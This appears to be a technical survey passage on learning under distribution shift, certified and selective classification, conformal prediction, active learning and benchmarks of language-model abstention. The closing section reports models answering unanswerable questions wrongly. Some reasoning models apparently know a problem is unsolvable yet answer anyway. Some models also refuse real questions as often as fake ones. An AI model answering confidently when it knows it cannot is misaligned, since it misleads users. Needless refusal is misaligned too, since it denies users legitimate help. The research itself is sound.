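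A positive correlation across all the new data can also hide a negative one in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 classifiers to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from a new hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on the old images and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. But on a subset containing 77% of the new images, the correlation was −0.60, so classifiers that were more accurate on the old images tended to be less accurate on that subset.

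Both can be true if, for example, one classifier gets 80% of the large subset and 60% of the remaining images right, and another gets 78% and 90%. The second is more accurate overall, by 80.8% to 75.4%, but less accurate on the large subset, which contains more than three quarters of the images.

Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset by searching for images that made the correlation as low as possible, so some negative correlation was expected. To guard against this, they measured the final correlation on classifiers they hadn't used in the search. Subsets chosen at random kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the images that most classifiers got wrong had a correlation near zero. The reversed subset ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to more than three quarters of the chest X-rays. These results make chance an unlikely explanation, but someone using the classifier in a new hospital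 would have no simple way of knowing which patients belong to the subset.

### Newer models and older benchmarks

For models trained on a large part of the internet, it is often unclear whether a test set comes from a different source. ImageNet-C, long the standard test of robustness, adds blur, noise and similar defects to ordinary photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web images already contain all of these defects. Recent models score close to the maximum on such tests, possibly because they have trained on similar images.

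Li and colleagues built a replacement test from six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles that are themselves other photographs. Of the 58 vision models they tested, the best did at least as well as the best of 19 human observers, whereas people had done better in earlier comparisons. So the models' progress isn't due only to familiar test images. Most models still failed on the hardest distortions, but the difficulty of these had been set so that either people or one standard network would be reduced to guessing.

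The benchmarks with natural shifts have lasted better. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tested a version of CLIP, a widely used model that learned from captioned web images, on the animal photographs and satellite images from WILDS. The model scored low on both without further training, and fine-tuning improved its scores substantially. The tumour images are also still in use. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) treats the three hospitals that share a scanner as the source and the two with other scanners as targets. These studies use fairly small specialised models, so they provide little evidence about the largest general-purpose models of 2026.

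Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that best handle misleading features on one benchmark can do badly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

### Testing the new inputs and refusing if necessary

The impossibility results apply to learners that must always return a classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow the learner to examine unlabelled target inputs and refuse. In the realisable setting, where one hypothesis in the class gives the right labels in both places, the learner has to meet two conditions:

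- *Soundness*: if it accepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ its classifier has a target error of at most ε, whatever the target distribution is.
- *Completeness*: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without the second condition, a learner that always refused would qualify.

One of their tests is based on how often the surviving hypotheses disagree. After the four training mushrooms in the first section, three one-feature rules were left: poisonous when the smell is foul, when the flesh bruises, and when the cap is not scaly. If one of these rules is right everywhere, then whenever all three agree on a mushroom, their label is correct. The collector gathers a large sample of unlabelled mushrooms from a new wood and counts how many the rules disagree on. If they disagree on 2% of the sample, she can use any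 of the three with an error of about 2% at most, but if they disagree on 40%, she refuses to use them. To satisfy completeness as well, she needs enough labelled examples that the surviving rules agree on nearly all mushrooms from the old wood.

For some classes, that takes far too many examples. A half-space may label nearly every source input "edible", which gives the learner little information about where the half-space's boundary lies. Klivans and colleagues handle such cases with a second test. The learner writes each yes as +1 and each no as −1, then calculates the average of every feature and every product of up to k different features, on both the source and the target inputs. With ten features and k = 2, there are 55 averages for each. The learner refuses if any average differs noticeably between source and target. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled examples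 and uses the polynomial's sign as the label.

This works for labelling functions that lie between two polynomials on every input, where the two polynomials are close together on the source distribution. The squared gap between the polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on averages of products of features. If those averages are the same on the source and target distributions, the polynomials are also close together on the target, and the labelling function still lies between them.

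With n features that follow a bell-curve distribution, comparing averages alone takes roughly n^(1/ε²) steps for half-spaces, and combining the two tests reduces this to n^(O(log(1/ε))). A function is *monotone* if changing a feature from no to yes never changes the label from poisonous to edible. When all descriptions are equally common, known methods learn monotone functions to a fixed accuracy in about 2^(√n) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, but any learner that also certifies its error on a new source needs a number of steps exponential in n.

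The certificate still depends on an assumption about labels. When no hypothesis is perfect on both sources, Klivans and colleagues can guarantee only that the target error is at most ε plus a constant multiple of λ, and they prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. In the wood with even cap widths, λ was 99%, so a learner could accept and still mislabel every mushroom.

A refusal doesn't mean that the classifier is bad. Under the original definition, the learner may refuse because of a tiny, harmless difference between the distributions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) requires learners to accept when the distributions are moderately close. Another method, in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024), first checks the spread of the new inputs. It refuses if their average square in any direction is more than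 2, and otherwise runs a finer test of the hypotheses' disagreements.

*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) describes rapid progress by November 2026 on such "self-certifying" algorithms, including ones that check assumptions about wrong labels. The guarantees of Klivans and colleagues cover half-spaces, decision trees and simple formulas when the source inputs come from a few standard distributions, but not a neural network trained on photographs.

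### Inputs that someone chooses

A guarantee about average error assumes that inputs are chosen without regard to the classifier's mistakes. A dishonest mushroom seller may look for those mistakes. If the classifier has a true error of 0.1%, a seller who knows the right labels and can see the classifier's answers will find a mistake after about 1,000 random mushrooms on average. The seller can then offer only mushrooms with the same description, and the classifier will be wrong about all of them. Even if the true error is one in a million, a program may be able to try a million inputs with little computation.

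An opponent can also raise the error rate a lot with small changes. Suppose all 1,024 descriptions are equally common and the classifier is wrong about ten of them, so its error is about 1%. Now let an opponent replace each mushroom with another that differs from it in at most one feature. Each wrong description has ten neighbours, so the opponent can cause a mistake from up to 10 × 11 = 110 descriptions, or 11% of the total. If the opponent can change two features, the number rises to as many as 560, or 55%. Testing on a held-out set of ordinary mushrooms measures the 1% error but not the error an opponent can cause.

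The certificates of Klivans and colleagues apply even when an opponent has chosen the target distribution, as long as the labels follow the same function and the collector's unlabelled sample comes from that distribution. They therefore don't apply if a seller offers ordinary mushrooms while the collector is sampling and switches to different ones afterwards.

The collector can rule out mistakes on inputs the seller chooses only if she knows that the classifier is right on every input the seller can produce. With ten yes-or-no features, she could have the expert label all 1,024 descriptions, but with 40 there are about a trillion. Even a classifier that matches the expert on every description can label a poisonous mushroom edible if the seller can wash off its smell, because the mushroom's new description may be one that the expert has correctly labelled edible.

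## Declining to answer and asking the oracle for more labels

The tests in the previous section accept or refuse a classifier for a whole wood. A classifier can also decline to answer for individual mushrooms, which the collector can then throw away or take to the expert. In *selective classification*, the learner returns a classifier and a rule for when to decline. The classifier's *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers.

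### Answering only when every surviving rule agrees

The four training mushrooms from the first section leave 14 conjunctions in the version space. Each uses only the four requirements found earlier, which both poisonous specimens meet: a foul smell, bruising flesh, no scales on the cap and no green spores. It must include at least one of the first three, or it would classify the edible specimens as poisonous. There are 7 ways to do this, and the fourth requirement is optional, which gives 7 × 2 = 14 conjunctions.

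The most cautious learner answers only when all 14 conjunctions agree. They all classify a mushroom as poisonous if it meets all four requirements, and as edible if it has no foul smell, doesn't bruise and has a scaly cap. These two cases cover 192 of the 1,024 descriptions, and the learner declines the other 832. As with the three one-feature rules in the previous section, a unanimous answer can't be wrong if some conjunction is always right. This guarantee holds for every distribution, with no ε or δ.

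The learner can decide whether to answer without listing the version space. It adds the new mushroom to the sample, first as poisonous and then as edible, and declines if it finds one rule in the class that fits the first version and another that fits the second. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses this test for half-spaces and proves that no other learner guaranteed never to err can answer more often. When two surviving rules disagree, either could be the true one, so a learner that answers anyway could be wrong.

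The cost is in refusals. With probability at least 1 − δ, El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound limits the share of inputs declined to

(ln 2 × min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For the conjunctions, the smaller number is 1,024, so the collector needs 14,288 examples to be sure of declining at most 5% of mushrooms. A learner that always answers needed 312 for a 5% error. The bound is so much larger because the proof has to allow for every possible region of agreement, and there can be up to 2¹⁰²⁴ of those.

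Conjunctions may need fewer examples than that, but for some classes the bound is tight up to a constant factor. Suppose exactly one description is poisonous, and it doesn't grow in the collector's wood, where the other 1,023 are equally common. The cautious learner declines every description she hasn't seen, because any of them could be the poisonous one, and it needs about 3,060 mushrooms to bring refusals down to 5%. A learner that predicts "edible" until it sees a poisonous mushroom needs only 90 examples to guarantee an error below 5% in any wood.

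With infinitely many rules, the learner may keep declining even after seeing a huge sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener place two groups of points on arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between them as the true boundary. Each new point sticks out slightly beyond the labelled points of its own group, so some line fits the whole sample but separates the new point from its group. The learner therefore has to decline every time. This distribution is contrived, and they also show that refusals become rare for half-spaces when the measurements follow a mixture of bell curves.

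### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) lets an adversary choose each input, instead of assuming that inputs come from a fixed distribution. The learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", in which case it receives the label. One wrong answer means failure, and a good learner rarely has to say "I don't know". When labels are noisy, the learner predicts a probability to within ε, and may fail with probability δ.

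With noise-free labels, the unanimity rule declines to answer at most |H| − 1 times, because each label it receives after declining eliminates at least one hypothesis. A learner that memorises labels declines at most |X| times. For the 20 one-feature rules, these bounds are 19 and 1,024.

An adversary can make a learner of conjunctions say "I don't know" many more times. It first shows a poisonous mushroom with a yes for all ten features, then the 252 descriptions with exactly five yeses, all of them edible. Before each of these is labeled, the conjunction that requires only its five yeses still fits every earlier label, and so does the conjunction that requires all ten. The two disagree about the new description, so the learner has to say "I don't know" all 252 times. With 40 features and 20 yeses, the number is about 138 billion.

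Li and colleagues point out that a learner that guesses makes far fewer mistakes here than the number of times a learner that never guesses has to decline. A learner that answers "edible" whenever it is unsure makes at most 11 mistakes with ten features and 41 with 40, because the first mistake leaves one requirement per feature and each later mistake removes at least one more. However, each of these mistakes means calling a poisonous mushroom edible.

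### Declining inputs that an opponent has chosen

If an adversary reveals inputs one at a time, even intervals of cap width are impossible to learn. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that learning becomes feasible if the learner sees a batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which to decline. This holds even if the adversary knows the classifier and chooses the batch to exploit its mistakes, as the dishonest seller did.

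Their method has three steps.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch.
3. If there is such a rule, decline every input on which the two disagree, and search again among the rest. Otherwise stop, and use h for the remaining inputs.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Suppose ε is 5% and h is the rule "poisonous when the cap is red". If 30% of the batch are odourless red caps, the search finds the smell rule and the learner declines them. If only 3% are, the learner answers them all and may get them all wrong, whereas the unanimity rule would have declined them.

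The guarantee limits both wrong answers and wrongly declined inputs. When the search stops, h gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the batch. If it gave more, the search would have found the true rule, which agrees with h on the training examples, or another rule that disagrees with h on even more of the batch. The learner also never declines a training example, so it rarely declines a fresh input from the same source. For a class with d = 10 and δ = 0.01, about 145,000 labelled examples and an equally large batch are enough to limit mistakes to 5% of the batch, and wrongly declined mushrooms from the training source to another 5%.

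With a fixed number of examples, halving the limit on mistakes roughly doubles the limit on refusals. Halving both takes about four times as many examples. This is unavoidable in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that mistakes and refusals together can't always be brought below about √(d/n). Ordinary learning without a shift achieves about d/n.

The learner needs the unlabelled batch because a repeated mistake looks suspicious only when many copies of it cluster together. The number of refusals in the new wood also has no fixed limit, since the learner may have to send the expert an entire batch if it contains only odourless red caps.

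The labelling function must stay the same between training and testing, and the main guarantee assumes that it belongs to the class. If the best rule in the class has an error of η on both the training and test distributions, no method can guarantee a combined rate of mistakes and refusals below about √η, so even η = 1% can lead to a combined rate of around 10%, up to a constant factor. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where the training data under-represent some group of people, because the refusals would then fall mainly on that group.

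### A guarantee about the average

*Conformal prediction* gives a much weaker guarantee about each mushroom, but it doesn't require a perfect hypothesis or a small hypothesis class. The classifier returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Returning both "edible" and "poisonous" amounts to declining to answer.

In one version, the collector holds back 99 labelled mushrooms and gives each a score for how badly the classifier's prediction fits its label. For a new mushroom, she keeps every label whose score is no higher than the 95th smallest of those 99 scores. If the 100 mushrooms are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, the score of the new mushroom's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The labels she keeps therefore include the correct one with a probability of at least 95%.

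This 95% is an average over mushrooms. If 5% of them have green spores, the sets could be wrong about every green-spored mushroom and right about all others. Definite answers can also be correct less than 95% of the time. If the classifier returns both labels for 80% of mushrooms, those sets always contain the correct label, so all the errors can fall among the other 20%, making one definite answer in four wrong.

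*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) addresses the second problem for language models. For each confidence threshold, it uses labelled calibration questions to estimate the error rate among the answers given, then adds a margin for chance. It chooses the most permissive threshold at which this total meets the target. This limits the error rate among definite answers, but only on average. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider average guarantees insufficient where a single error could be very harmful. They also note that exchangeability is only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution.

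### Choosing which mushrooms to label

If the expert's time is limited, the collector can ask for only the labels she can't already infer. This is called *active learning*, and it can greatly reduce the number of labels she needs. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous exactly when its cap is wider than some threshold, and she wants an error of at most 0.1% with δ = 0.01. The strip argument used earlier for intervals can be adapted to a single boundary, and it shows that ln(200)/0.001, or about 5,300, random labels are enough.

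Instead, she can collect the same 5,300 mushrooms without labels, sort them by width and show the expert the middle one. If it is edible, so are all the narrower ones, and if it is poisonous, so are all the wider ones. Each label halves the number of places where the threshold could be, so 13 labels determine all 5,300.

This can fail for intervals. If the poisonous caps lie in a narrow band of widths that holds just over 0.1% of mushrooms, the learner can't start halving until it has found the band. Each "edible" label rules out only the bands that contain that width, so finding the right one can take about 1,000 labels. If the band holds 20% of mushrooms, a handful of evenly spaced labels will find it, and the learner can then locate each edge by halving. The savings therefore depend on the labelling function as well as the class.

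Steve Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient*, θ, measures this difference. For a given r, consider the share of mushrooms on which at least two rules with true error at most r disagree, divided by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any r from ε upwards. With thresholds, a rule with an error of at most r has its boundary within r of the true one, so the rules disagree on a share of at most 2r, and θ is 2. With intervals and no poisonous mushrooms, every interval that holds a share r of mushrooms has an error of r, wherever it lies. Every mushroom is inside some of these intervals and outside others, so the rules disagree on all the mushrooms, and θ is 1/ε, or 1,000 here.

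If the surviving rules all have error at most r, they disagree on at most a share θr of mushrooms, and the learner asks only about those. To halve r, it needs an error of about 1/(2θ) within that group, which takes about θd labels, ignoring logarithms. Reaching error ε takes about log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is roughly θd log(1/ε) labels. If θ is as large as 1/ε, this is no better than labeling randomly chosen mushrooms, which takes roughly d/ε labels.

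The same coefficient, θ, limits how often a learner declines to answer. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that, under a technical condition, a learner that may decline can match the best hypothesis in the class even when none is perfect. The share it declines is proportional to θ and shrinks as the sample grows. Their exact method requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes, which is often too slow, so they also offer an approximation.

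### Inventing inputs and asking for counterexamples

The active learner described so far chooses from mushrooms that exist. In Angluin's 1988 paper, the learner can ask about any description, which is called a membership query, and aims to identify f exactly. If f is a conjunction and the learner starts with one poisonous mushroom, ten membership queries are enough. The learner changes one feature at a time and asks whether the result is still poisonous. If it isn't, the rule requires that feature. An adversary who controlled the inputs could force a learner for the same class to refuse 252 times.

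Angluin also considered *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and the oracle either confirms it or returns an input it misclassifies. Finding a single poisonous description among the 1,024 took up to 1,023 membership queries. If the learner instead proposes "nothing is poisonous", the only counterexample is the poisonous description, so one equivalence query finds it. The same proposal finds the narrow band of cap widths. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Beygelzimer and others that asking for counterexamples can sometimes speed up learning exponentially.

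No expert can check a rule against every possible mushroom. The collector can instead test it on random labelled mushrooms, but that again gives her only a guarantee with ε and δ.

### Ambiguity as a problem for AI alignment

Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed work on *inductive ambiguity identification* as part of a research agenda for AI alignment. The system they want would recognise when its training data leave a label badly underdetermined, and ask a person only then. They illustrate the problem with an old parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to measure brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A learner that kept both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses would have asked for help when it first saw an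 American tank in sunshine.

The "knows what it knows" model offers something close to a guarantee that "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". It also allows inputs to change in response to the system, as when an army starts disguising its tanks. But efficient learners of this kind existed only for simple classes, such as small finite ones and linear functions of a few variables.

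The more fundamental objection is that the true function may lie outside the class. All 14 conjunctions from the four-mushroom sample classify a mushroom with green spores, no foul smell, no bruising and a scaly cap as edible. If all green-spored mushrooms are poisonous, the unanimous answer is wrong for 64 of the 192 descriptions on which the learner answers. Later examples may eliminate every conjunction in the class and so reveal the problem, but the learner may make fatal mistakes first.

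A larger class makes this less likely, but the learner then refuses to answer more often. If the class contains every function, the functions that fit the sample split evenly on each unseen description, so the learner can answer only for descriptions it has already seen. Taylor and colleagues mention a version of the model for when no hypothesis is perfect, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear functions.

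MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) suggests a weaker assumption, called a *grain of truth*. The learner has a prior distribution Q over labelling functions, and Q is assumed to give every function at least 1/k of the weight that the correct but unknown distribution P gives it. As with the universal mixture earlier, the learner's total log loss then exceeds that of someone who knows P by at most log₂ k bits. The assumption still requires the true function to have some weight in Q, and a limit on total loss doesn't prevent one disastrous mistake. MIRI reported early results in which the learner avoided catastrophic behaviour in some settings, but described the work as unfinished.

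### How well current models decline

Language models decline to answer because of how they were trained or because a separate program finds their confidence too low. Neither gives the certainty of the unanimity rule, which relies on a list of surviving hypotheses that language models don't keep.

In 2025 language models often failed to decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which the question doesn't state. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. In two comparisons, models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they came from. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models can represent internally that a problem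 is unsolvable and still give an answer.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured the same weakness on 6,000 difficult factual questions, with models instructed to answer only when confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always declines scores zero. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest.

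Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out questions that had become too easy, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67 and 79% right answers. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is still more than half of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon answered wrongly on only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. That rate doesn't measure knowledge, since a model could bring it to zero by declining every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

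A fair comparison of methods has to hold coverage fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. They compared TruthRL, which trains a model by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones but not refusals, with a confidence threshold applied to the original model without retraining it. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's model declined wrong, compared with 84.6% for the best threshold method, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only for accuracy and then added a threshold, the error rate among answers was 1.5 points lower on average than with TruthRL, and users could still adjust how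 often the model declined.

*PhantomBench* (2026) also found that a model that refuses often does not necessarily judge well when to refuse. In its tests of mostly small open models, those that declined more often when asked about nonexistent concepts also tended to decline more often when asked about real ones.

How reliably a model declines also depends on what is wrong with the question. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed necessary information from clinical cases, and even the best of several older models declined less than 40% of the time. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested a model on altered tax cases. The model declined to calculate the tax when facts were missing, but when facts contradicted each other, it gave the answer to the original case 63–76% of the time.
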